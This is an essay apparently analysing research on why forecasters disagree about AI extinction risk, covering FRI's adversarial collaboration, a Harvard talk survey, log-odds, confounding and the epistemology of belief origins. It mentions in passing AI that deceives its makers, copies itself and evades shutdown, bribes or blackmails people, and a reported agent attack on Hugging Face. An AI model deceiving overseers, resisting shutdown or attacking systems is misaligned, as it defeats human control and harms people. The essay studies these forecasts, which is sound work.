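| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of AI risk | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that evaluators find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

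If evaluators find these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly will. If evaluators don't find them, the two will disagree less. FRI combined their probabilities that evaluators will find the abilities into one of about 22%, and used it to take a weighted average of the two outcomes. On FRI's measure, which is based on log scores like the one for Alice, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%.

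Rosenberg and colleagues say this would narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5. They apply the 5.35% reduction to the gap in percentage points, but that gap doesn't shrink at the same rate as the measure behind the 5.35%. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7, so the question would be expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

Even this small effect depends on whose odds we use. By Yael's odds, her average estimate after the answer is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%, the same as her starting estimate. Blake's average barely changes either, so the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. By Blake's odds, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points, because Blake is more confident than Yael that the news will be reassuring.

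The same arithmetic explains why some questions seemed to increase disagreement. On whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates, the median pair were Riley, who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, who put it at 0.0000001%. Riley would drop to 15% if the researchers did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire wouldn't move. A yes would be the reassuring answer, and Claire thought it much less likely than Riley did (1% versus 20%). FRI's measure therefore predicts that their disagreement will grow by about 10%, whereas the expected growth is zero using Riley's own probabilities.

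A question can have a low score even if its answer will make a large difference. For Blake and Yael, the expected change of one point is an average of a 3.5-point narrowing and a 7.6-point widening. Several answers together could matter more than one, but FRI didn't ask for forecasts that combined them. With those limits, the evidence suggests that different expectations for the years to 2030 account for only a small part of the disagreement.

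Most of the questions will have answers by 2030, but dramatic events before then may not settle them. For example, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't by itself settle the question about evaluators, which requires evaluators to conclude that AI has all three abilities.

### When people like me change their minds

For sceptics, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For concerned participants, it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Each group already trusted the people its question was about.

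| Question | Value to the median sceptic | Value to the median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will superforecasters become more worried? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will alignment researchers become less worried? | 0% | 2.43% |

The figures are percentages of the highest possible value of information. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said a change in those researchers' views wouldn't affect their own estimates. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that if they weren't convincing now, they might not be convincing after changing their views either.

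A person's social circle is a personal factor, so this result could mean that people adopt the opinions around them. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that those opinions matter only as a sign of underlying evidence. If a careful colleague changes her mind by 2030, she has probably seen some surprising evidence, which would probably persuade her friends too.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could show participants new evidence about AI and tell a randomly chosen half that most of their peers had changed their minds after seeing it. If peers' opinions matter only as a sign that evidence exists, this information should have little effect on people who have just read the evidence. It might still have some effect, because people can reasonably doubt their own reading of a technical result.

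Whichever explanation is right, disagreement lasts longer when people trust only their own group. Each group ignores some signals that the other would take seriously, so a change of mind in one may never spread to the other.

### This century and the next thousand years

The sceptics and the concerned participants gave very different estimates of catastrophe but had almost the same expectations of powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance of this by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

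They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said never.

Sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. The last few tasks may be very hard to automate, as has been the case with self-driving cars. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and without good robots an AI would have difficulty controlling physical resources. Societies may also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Concerned participants replied that an AI could act through computer systems, or by bribing and blackmailing people, and that it would speed up its own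 development once it matched human researchers.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 out of 10, each caused by AI or people's misuse of it.

| Period in which a bad outcome occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
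| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The two groups disagreed much less here than about extinction by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

Some of this agreement comes from the broader definition, which counts an AI-run surveillance state that makes most people miserable the same as extinction. Sceptics thought misery through misuse of AI was slightly more likely this century than concerned participants did (4% versus 2%). The groups still disagreed about whether AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, with medians of 12% among concerned participants and about 0.02% among sceptics. They also disagreed when the definition included mass deaths but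 not misery. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics.

The rest of the agreement depends on forecasts for the distant future. Nobody has a track record for such forecasts, and many participants said they had little confidence in theirs. The safest conclusion from the table is that a low estimate for 2100 doesn't always mean a person thinks AI is safe. Several sceptics said their own estimates were alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

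The groups also disagreed about what goals a powerful AI would have. Sceptics thought an AI could have any of an enormous number of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. One pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but nobody tries to kill every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants answered that an AI might kill people without hating them, either because it saw them as a threat to its plans or by using up the resources they need to live, as humans have done to many animals. One added that even if most AIs had limited and harmless goals, somebody would eventually build one with an unlimited goal, and AIs with strict limits on their actions might be unable to stop it.

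People who agreed about the level of AI risk could still interpret the same future event in opposite ways. FRI asked participants how their estimates of AI risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said they would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Within the concerned group, five would raise their estimates and six would lower them. Such growth would show that AI was very powerful, but also that people had controlled it well enough to make money from it.

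### Slow change or a cleverer species

The two groups started from the opposed reference points that Lohn describes. Sceptics tended to start from the view that change is slow, because new technologies take decades to spread, old ones last longer than predicted, and humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. From this starting point, a claim that humanity will go extinct within 77 years needs extraordinary evidence.

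Concerned participants tended to start from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. From this starting point, the claim that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent than themselves is the extraordinary one.

Evidence can change a person's reference point, even though it comes before most of the argument. One concerned participant had relied on the extinction of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared. After finding evidence that this record was less bleak than they had thought, they cut their risk estimate by about a quarter. Sceptics could similarly test their own reference point by checking how often people who expected slow change were right about earlier technologies.

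The starting point also affects how people multiply probabilities. A concerned participant whom the study calls Teshi described two styles of reasoning. In "default-success", people assume that humanity survives unless a series of things goes wrong. In "default-failure", they assume that it dies out unless a series of things goes right.

Suppose that extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance. The chance of all five is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that survival requires five things to go right, each with a 95% chance. The chance of all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of extinction. These numbers are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' initial medians, and neither calculation requires an unreasonable estimate for any single step.

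Both calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. An AI clever enough to deceive its makers, for example, is also more likely to evade shutdown, so a sceptic who treats these as independent hurdles will underestimate the risk. Someone who assumes failure by default can overestimate it by treating safeguards as independent when success with one makes the others more likely to work. The two could make progress by writing a single list of steps and estimating the probability of each one given those before it.

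Rosenberg and colleagues also found that concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. The researchers treat this as part of a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned that conclusion. One argued that it would hold only if concerned participants also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they trusted such arguments only about AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to.

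Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions people have to defend. Nobody has ever built a machine much cleverer than humans, so a sceptic can point to the historical record. Someone who expects a break with that record needs an argument with several steps to explain why it will happen. If this is right, worrying about AI causes the preference for theory, rather than the other way round.

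Researchers could help settle this by giving both groups several questions unrelated to AI, on which a long theoretical argument and past experience support different answers. If the concerned participants still sided with theory more often, the preference would be general. The answers would also show which habit led to better forecasts, if the questions resolved within a few years.

### Personality and recruitment

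Rosenberg and colleagues tentatively suggest that the sceptics may be more conscientious, because they spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and kept in closer touch by email. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants would score higher on openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and an interest in unusual ideas.

FRI didn't give anyone a personality test, and the sceptics' behaviour has simpler explanations. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters, a title that takes careful work to earn, and FRI had chosen the sceptics from people who had already completed good work for it in the tournament. Conscientious people would be common in a group chosen this way, whatever its members thought about AI. The concerned participants came through recommendations, and may simply have had less free time.

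The same problem affects every comparison between the groups, because they differed in forecasting record, professional knowledge, social circle and how FRI had found them, as well as in their estimates. Several concerned participants had strong public records of accurate short-range forecasts, and two of the sceptics were domain experts, but that is too few people to separate the effects of expertise and forecasting skill. A better design would also recruit worried superforecasters and unworried AI safety researchers. If the worried superforecasters reasoned like the worried safety researchers, that would suggest the style of reasoning is linked to people's estimates rather than their profession.

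The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. Its strength is its detailed record of what well-informed people said would change their minds, and how little their views changed after weeks of discussion.

### A public event and a set of podcasts

By contrast, the Harvard event of March 2026 seems to show that people can change their minds about AI risk in an hour. Soares's talk took 13 minutes, and discussion and questions filled the rest. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of AI risk rose from 50% to 70%.

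The rise in the median overstates the change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* recorded answers in seven ranges, and the medians are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges. When the median is near the edge of a range, it can jump 20 points if a few people change their answers. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Of those who did, 29 people raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

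The people who moved were mostly those who knew least about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern helps reconcile the event with FRI's study. The sceptics knew the arguments well by the end of the eight weeks, and the Harvard results suggest that such people change their estimates little. People can change their estimates in an evening when an argument is new to them, but they learn almost nothing new from hearing it repeatedly.

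Before the event, people with more and less prior knowledge gave similar risk estimates. Afterwards, those who had known more gave lower estimates on average, and the correlation between prior knowledge and estimated risk was −0.25. A researcher who surveyed the audience only after the event might have concluded that knowing the arguments makes people less worried, when in fact a talk had made the newcomers more worried.

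Audience members, especially newcomers, also became more confident in their answers, but their estimates didn't necessarily become more accurate. The study's other limits (a self-selected audience, a speaker who co-wrote the paper and no comparison group) apply to confidence too. Without a later survey, the study can't show how long either change lasted.

The Harvard question is hard to compare directly with FRI's study because respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption rules out the main reason that concerned participants in FRI's study gave for lowering their estimates, which was that governments and the public might step in. Someone who expected intervention could answer 70% to the Harvard question and still have a much lower P(doom).

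Researchers can also study disagreement by analyzing people's arguments instead of asking for numerical estimates. *Why They Disagree* broke down arguments about AI risk from podcasts into their premises. It traced the disagreement more to premises about cause and effect than to moral values. However, the arguments that podcast guests choose to give in public may not be the ones that first persuaded them.

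FRI's participants, who wrote under pseudonyms in the published study, disagreed in much the same way. They argued about how soon AI would surpass people at everything, what goals it would develop, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond, but not about whether extinction would be bad. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

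## Splitting a gap between two forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI. At the end, the median sceptic put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The two groups may have started with different beliefs about the risk, or they may have interpreted the same evidence differently, and personal factors could affect either. The final percentages aren't enough to tell which happened, but asking participants a few more questions might help.

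### Evidence in log-odds

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, so the two groups' odds differ by a factor of about 208.

Odds are useful here because evidence multiplies them. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds are her old odds times a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a catastrophe is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if one isn't. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

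log-odds of the forecast = log-odds of the prior + log(ratio 1) + log(ratio 2) + …

In base-10 log odds, the concerned group's 20% is −0.60 and the sceptics' 0.12% is −2.92, a gap of 2.32. To reach 20%, a sceptic would need evidence 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Three pieces of evidence would be enough if each were about six times as likely. But each ratio has to take the earlier evidence into account, so three newspaper reports of one incident don't count three times.

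Nearly all the narrowing between the medians during the study came from the concerned group when measured in percentage points. In log-odds, the sceptics account for 39% of the narrowing, because the rise in their median from 0.10% to 0.12% multiplied their odds by 1.2.

Measuring gaps in percentage points can also make people seem to disagree about evidence when they don't. Suppose both groups learn something that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptics' forecast rises from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the concerned participants' forecast rises from 20% to 71%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 70, but it stays at 2.32 in log-odds.

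Log-odds have their own drawbacks. A forecast of 0% has no finite log-odds, and under Bayes' rule no evidence could raise it. The scale also gives great weight to differences between tiny probabilities, and people may not hold such probabilities very firmly. A new question format moved the public's median by a factor of 600,000, which is far larger than a factor of 208.

### Different priors or different readings

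The invented numbers below show two ways to arrive at 0.12% and 20%.

| | Sceptic's prior | Evidence multiplies her odds by | Concerned person's prior | Evidence multiplies his odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different priors, same reading | 0.06% | 2 | 11% | 2 |
| Same prior, different readings | 1% | 0.12 | 1% | 25 |

In the first row, the two people agree about all the evidence they have seen since forming their priors. In the second, they began with the same view, but one found the evidence reassuring and the other found it alarming.

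To tell these cases apart, an interviewer could ask both people how likely an incident such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was if AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and how likely it was if AI won't. If the ratio of the first probability to the second is the same for both people, they disagree about something other than the weight of this evidence. If the ratios differ, the interviewer could ask why. *Why They Disagree* identifies a central tension in debates on existential risk between seeing AI as an artifact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and seeing it as a process that exceeds their foresight. Someone with the first view might treat the attack as a fault that engineers will fix and give a ratio close to 1, while someone with the second might give a much higher ratio.

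Lohn's brief for CSET recommends that policymakers ask two similar questions about any AI risk: how strong is the evidence that it will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Both people should give the same answers in the first row of the table but different answers in the second.

Future evidence is easier to ask about, because people can say what they would believe if it appeared. For example, the answers that Yael (concerned) and Blake (a sceptic) gave in FRI's study imply likelihood ratios of 1.48 for her and 1.10 for him if AI were found to be able to copy itself and evade shutdown. If Blake adopted Yael's ratio, his estimate would rise only from 0.20% to about 0.30%. For this pair and this question, existing views explain far more of the gap between the forecasts than differences in how the two would interpret the new evidence.

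Those existing views already reflect earlier evidence, though. The concerned participants often started from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, an example that rests on an interpretation of the fossil record. How much of the gap comes from the prior therefore depends on which evidence the interviewer includes in it. Asking people what they believed before ChatGPT sets a cutoff date, but worried people may wrongly remember having always been worried, so estimates recorded at the time are more reliable.

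Economists have found signs of both kinds of disagreement. *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (2024) cites a study of forecasters who interpreted the same information about inflation differently, and describes theories that trace disagreement to different priors. In *Why do forecasters disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) found that differences in information couldn't explain why economic forecasters kept disagreeing, and attributed the disagreement to the forecasters' priors or models. A forecaster's model determines how she reads evidence, so this result could fit either row of the table.

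When two people still disagree after a long discussion, a theorem by Robert Aumann gives one reason to suspect that their priors differ. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people with the same priors must assign the same probabilities once their probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. Two ideally rational people in the second row would therefore have stopped disagreeing. But the theorem doesn't rule out lasting disagreement between people who aren't fully rational.

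In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) favour this second explanation for the results of FRI's 2022 tournament. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when embarrassing feedback was unlikely to arrive soon. Strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

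Extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of this. The economists Patton and Timmermann studied also disagreed most at long horizons, and *Term Structure of Uncertainty* notes that those forecasts looked no more than two years ahead. The error about other people's forecasts is stronger evidence, because there was a correct answer, but misjudging what others think is different from misjudging AI.

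### A gap that use of AI didn't cause

Researchers who compare groups instead of individuals usually use regression. Suppose concern about AI depends only on age, with 60% of young people and 30% of old people concerned. Using AI has no effect on concern, but 80% of users are young, compared with 20% of non-users.

| Invented group | Young people | Old people | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
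| 1,000 AI users | 800, of whom 480 are concerned | 200, of whom 60 are concerned | 54% |
| 1,000 non-users | 200, of whom 120 are concerned | 800, of whom 240 are concerned | 36% |

A pollster who ignored age would find an 18-point gap between users and non-users. A regression that includes both age and use compares users with non-users of the same age, and gives the right answer:

share concerned = 30% + 30 points if young + 0 points if a user

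Age can't so easily explain the real gap in YouGov's 2023 poll, where 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity. Only 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, so age alone would have produced a slightly lower figure even if every frequent user had been under 30. Sampling error could account for the 3-point difference, but many frequent users must have been older than 30.

Adjusting for a confounder works well only if the survey measures it well. Suppose the invented survey recorded a fifth of each age group as belonging to the other. Among people recorded as young, 58% of users and 45% of non-users would be concerned, and the gap among those recorded as old would be just as large. About 13 of the original 18 points would remain after adjustment, so use would still seem to affect concern. Surveys rarely measure age that badly, but they can easily make errors that large with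 temperament or knowledge of AI.

### When adjusting changes the question

Age may affect concern by changing what people believe about AI. Those beliefs would then be a mediator, and adjusting for them could hide some of age's effect.

Suppose that 80% of the young people in the example, and 20% of the old, believe AI will surpass human intelligence. Suppose also that, at any age, 70% of those who believe this are concerned, compared with 20% of those who don't. Then 60% of the young and 30% of the old are concerned, as before. But among people with the same belief about whether AI will surpass human intelligence, age makes no difference.

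Both results are correct. Age makes a difference of 30 points in total, all of it through the belief. A regression that leaves out the belief measures this total, while one that includes it tests whether young and old people who agree about AI's future still differ in concern. A researcher who ran the second regression would be wrong to conclude that age has no influence.

The survey also can't show that the belief comes before the concern. People who are already worried may find it easier to believe that AI will surpass them, which could produce the same percentages.

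Something else, such as a love of science fiction, may also influence both the belief and the concern. Most young people in the example believe AI will surpass humans whether or not they read science fiction, but old people who believe it are more likely than other old people to be fans. Comparing young and old believers would then mean comparing ordinary young people with unusual old ones.

The same problem arises when researchers study a group that people chose to join. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, half know a lot about AI, half are worried about it, and the two traits are unrelated. A public talk on AI risk attracts half of the people with at least one of these traits, but a tenth of those with neither.

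At the talk, 50% of the knowledgeable people are worried, compared with 83% of the rest. A survey of the audience would suggest that knowledge reassures people, although it has no effect in this town. People who know little need some other reason to come, and for most of them it is worry. Among the people who stay at home, the false link is reversed, and 50% of the knowledgeable are worried, compared with 36% of the rest.

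Selection of this kind could explain why newcomers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* arrived with estimates similar to everyone else's, even if exposure to the arguments raises estimates in the general population. Nobody surveyed people who did not attend, so this explanation can't be checked.

### Bias, information and noise

A person's forecasts can also be inconsistent for no good reason. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to separate this inconsistency from a steady tendency to forecast too high or too low.

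They illustrate the idea with two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters estimate the chance of two heads, which is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. The variation in her answers is information because it is related to the outcome. A forecaster who knows neither result but wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will always say 36%, and this constant error is bias. A third forecaster hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. He also alternates between 50% and 0%, and his average is a correct 25%, but the variation in his answers is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

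In the full model, Z\* is the sum of all signals, past and future, that bear on an event, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster's total, Z, leaves out some relevant signals and may include irrelevant ones.

- Bias = average of Z − average of Z\*
- Information = covariance of Z and Z\* (how closely they move together)
- Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

The scale sets the variance of Z\* at 1, so information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience. Noise has no upper limit. At a noise level of 1, a forecaster picks up as many irrelevant signals as there are relevant ones in existence. Her reported probability is

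Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

where Φ is the function that turns a position on a standard bell curve into a probability.

Nobody can observe Z or Z\*, so Satopää and colleagues worked backwards from forecasts and outcomes. They assumed that both totals follow bell curves, that questions are independent, and that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise. They also assumed that forecasters don't know their own bias and noise, since anyone who did would correct for them. They then used Bayesian statistics to estimate bias, information and noise for two groups at once, treating every combination of values as equally likely at the start.

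Satopää and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, whose members forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2015. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. How much a group gains from removing bias depends on how noisy its forecasts still are, so they changed bias, information and noise in all six possible orders and averaged the results.

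The table shows how much each change reduced the comparison group's expected Brier score for forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known.

| Comparison | Questions | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 191 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for teams | 87 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Working in teams, without training | 87 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
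| Working in teams, with training | 191 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 140 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 140 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Reducing noise was the largest source of improvement in every comparison. The training was a tutorial on avoiding biases such as neglecting base rates, but nearly all its benefit came from making forecasts less erratic.

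Untrained individuals also overestimated change. The status quo changed on about 20% of the questions used to compare them with superforecasters, but a forecaster with their bias and no information or noise would have put the chance of change at 32%. Superforecasters had little or no bias. This doesn't establish that FRI's concerned participants overestimate change too. Most of FRI's sceptics were superforecasters, but several of the concerned participants also had strong forecasting records, and a bias on questions about elections and treaties may not carry over to AI.

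The comparisons with superforecasters also partly reflect that superforecasters are selected for their top scores. Noisy forecasters rarely get such scores, so the group will have little noise whatever else its members share.

The main limitation for research on personal factors is that the model gives each group a single level of bias. Suppose half of a group always forecasts 10 points too high and the other half always forecasts 10 points too low. These errors cancel out in the group's bias, and the model counts much of the difference between the halves as noise. Each person's error could be consistent and come from her age or career, but the model wouldn't show it.

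Satopää and colleagues say researchers could in principle let bias, information and noise vary with age, sex or expertise. But the model would then have to account for which forecasters have information in common, and many combinations of individual and shared knowledge are impossible. For example, two people can't each know more than half of everything relevant without some overlap. It would be simpler to treat young and old forecasters as the two groups. That would show whether one age group is more biased than the other, but not whether age is the cause.

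The model did reveal one bias that may have had a personal motive. About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams because their average forecasts fell below the true rate of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were gambling to come first. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% gets a slightly better score if it doesn't happen, which is the usual outcome. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the same method on language models and found that those trained with different scoring rules improved through different mixtures of bias, information and noise.

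*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. If most AI researchers share a bias, surveying more of them will make the average steadier but leave the bias in place. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) therefore suggests removing bias before combining forecasts.

Researchers need outcomes to measure bias before they can remove it. Without outcomes, they can't know how far a group's average is from the truth, or which of its changes of mind followed relevant signals. One outcome isn't enough. The forecaster Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 election, and her defeat doesn't show whether his estimate was biased, noisy or reasonable. In simulations, Satopää and colleagues' estimates became steadily more precise as the number of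 questions rose from 10 to 200.

Forecasts of existential catastrophe can't be checked against 200 outcomes. The closest substitute is a set of shorter-range questions about AI, such as the 37 that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its 22 participants, most of which will have answers by 2030. But 37 is fewer than half the number of questions in any of the comparisons above, and the answers won't be independent. As FRI points out, if evaluators find that AI seeks power, AI is also more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI by itself. Even a precise measurement of bias on those questions might not apply to forecasts for 2100.

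### Asking the same people again

Researchers can see some of what the model leaves out by questioning the same people repeatedly. They can then tell whether a forecaster is above the average every time, which shows a lasting difference from the others, or above it in March and below it in April, which may just be inconsistency. Patton and Timmermann found that differences between economic forecasters persisted over time, so they weren't all noise.

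*Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) describes a regression that splits up each change in a professional forecaster's predictions:

revision = α + ω × last prediction error + η × previous forecast + remainder

Here α is each person's usual tendency to revise up or down, whatever the news. The weight ω measures how strongly forecasters respond to public news, represented by the error in their last prediction, and η measures how their previous forecast affects the revision. The regression treats the remainder as private information, but it could also reflect moods and typing errors.

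This method doesn't work directly for P(doom), since nobody ever learns how wrong their last estimate was. Researchers could replace the prediction error with a score for each month's AI news, but forecasters might disagree about whether the news was good or bad.

A simpler way to measure inconsistency is to ask people the same question twice within a few days. Annenberg's two surveys were four months apart, but the correlation of 0.64 between them gives a rough upper limit on the noise. If nobody had really changed their mind and the errors were random, 36% of the variation in answers would be noise. This noise largely averages out when comparing large groups, but not when comparing two individuals.

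Asking the same people twice also holds their backgrounds constant. The 89 people who answered both surveys at Harvard had the same age, sex and education before and after the talk, so changes in those traits can't explain why their estimates rose. Background could still affect how people respond to a talk, but the 25 people with academic affiliations and the 64 others didn't differ significantly in how far their estimates moved, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

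Log-odds are also useful here because moving up by one of the survey's seven ranges doesn't always change the odds by the same factor. Going by the midpoints, a move from 50% to 70% multiplies a person's odds by 2.3, while a move from 87.5% to 97.5% multiplies them by 5.6. Someone who makes the second move changes her estimate by half as many percentage points but treats the talk as much stronger evidence.

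Subtracting someone's first forecast from her second removes everything about her that stayed the same, including her character and her prior. The difference can show how she responded to an hour of argument, but not why she started at 50% when someone else started at 5%.

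## When the origin of a belief is a reason to revise it

Suppose the person who started at 50% is 25 years old and the one who started at 5% is 65. Each could tell the other, "You only think that because of your age." Both could be right about the cause, but they still wouldn't know how dangerous AI is. Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Even if an employee of an AI company says the risk is 1% because her salary depends on it, the risk may still be 1%.

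White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes a belief's causes from its grounds. In his example, he believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a reason for it, since most Owens are boys. By contrast, being 25 can cause a belief without being a reason for it. People who cite their own background in support of a belief mistake a cause for a reason. According to *Jerry Cohen an Appreciation*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued early in his career that a social role may help explain how someone came to a belief but can't justify it. A man who says "as a father, I put the risk at 30%" hasn't yet given a reason for his estimate.

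A belief's origin can still be evidence that the person who holds it has made a mistake. The difficulty is to say when.

### Oxford, Harvard and a subliminal message

Cohen had a personal interest in the problem. In his Gifford Lectures he describes growing up in a working-class communist family in Montreal in the 1940s, and says he still holds the belief in equality that he learned there. His best-known example is less political. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, recounts how Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") from those that depend on facts about the world. His worry went roughly like this:

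1. Philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, and those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments.
2. So he probably accepted it because he went to Oxford.
3. Going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.
4. So it seems irrational to go on believing in it as firmly as before.

The same reasoning would count against most religious and political convictions, and Cohen noted that we don't normally consider such beliefs irrational. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot argues that Cohen's argument about beliefs owed to upbringing is a fallacy. One possible objection is that the cause of a belief can also provide grounds for it, as Oxford would have done if it had shown Cohen better arguments. Cohen ruled that out by saying that both groups knew the same arguments, but many people who say "you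 only think that because you work at a lab" haven't ruled it out.

Vavova calls an influence irrelevant if it affected someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. She thinks many such influences are harmless, and uses an imaginary experiment to show when they aren't. Suppose you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and conclude that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants' videos contained subliminal messages, which led everyone who saw them to misread the data. You don't know whether your video contained them. It would be absurd to reason that, since pet therapy works and you believe it does, your video didn't contain the messages.

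She concludes from this that if you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you should revise your confidence to the extent that you can. "Independent" means that you can't use the disputed belief, or the arguments that led you to it, to show that you are reliable. A sceptic about AI risk breaks this rule if he says he was lucky that his career taught him to see through the hype. So does a worried person who says she was lucky to find the one online community that understood the danger.

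The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this kind of principle. He thought a person with good reasons for a belief could count it as luck that her upbringing led her to it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even proof that someone had hypnotised them into a belief. But she doesn't think the mere possibility of error requires any change. Anyone might be biased about AI in some way, but a specific finding, such as that people in your position usually overestimate risks, makes error more probable.

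Her principle doesn't always determine which way people should revise an estimate. For example, a lab employee might know that her job has affected her estimate. Her salary may have lowered it and her worried colleagues may have raised it. Unless she knows which influence was stronger, she has a reason to be less sure of her estimate but no reason to raise or lower it.

### Can both sides be rational?

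Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, offers people with an awkward upbringing a way to keep their beliefs. She defends permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion. It is hard to believe, for example, that there is an exact number of black ravens a person must see before it becomes rational to think all ravens are black. People can weigh evidence by different reasonable standards, so two of them can reach different conclusions without either being irrational. Her argument then runs as follows:

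1. Learning what caused your belief should make you much less confident only if it suggests that the belief is irrational.
2. In a permissive case, a different upbringing would have given you a different belief that was also rational.
3. So learning that your upbringing caused your belief doesn't suggest that it is irrational.
4. You can therefore keep it.

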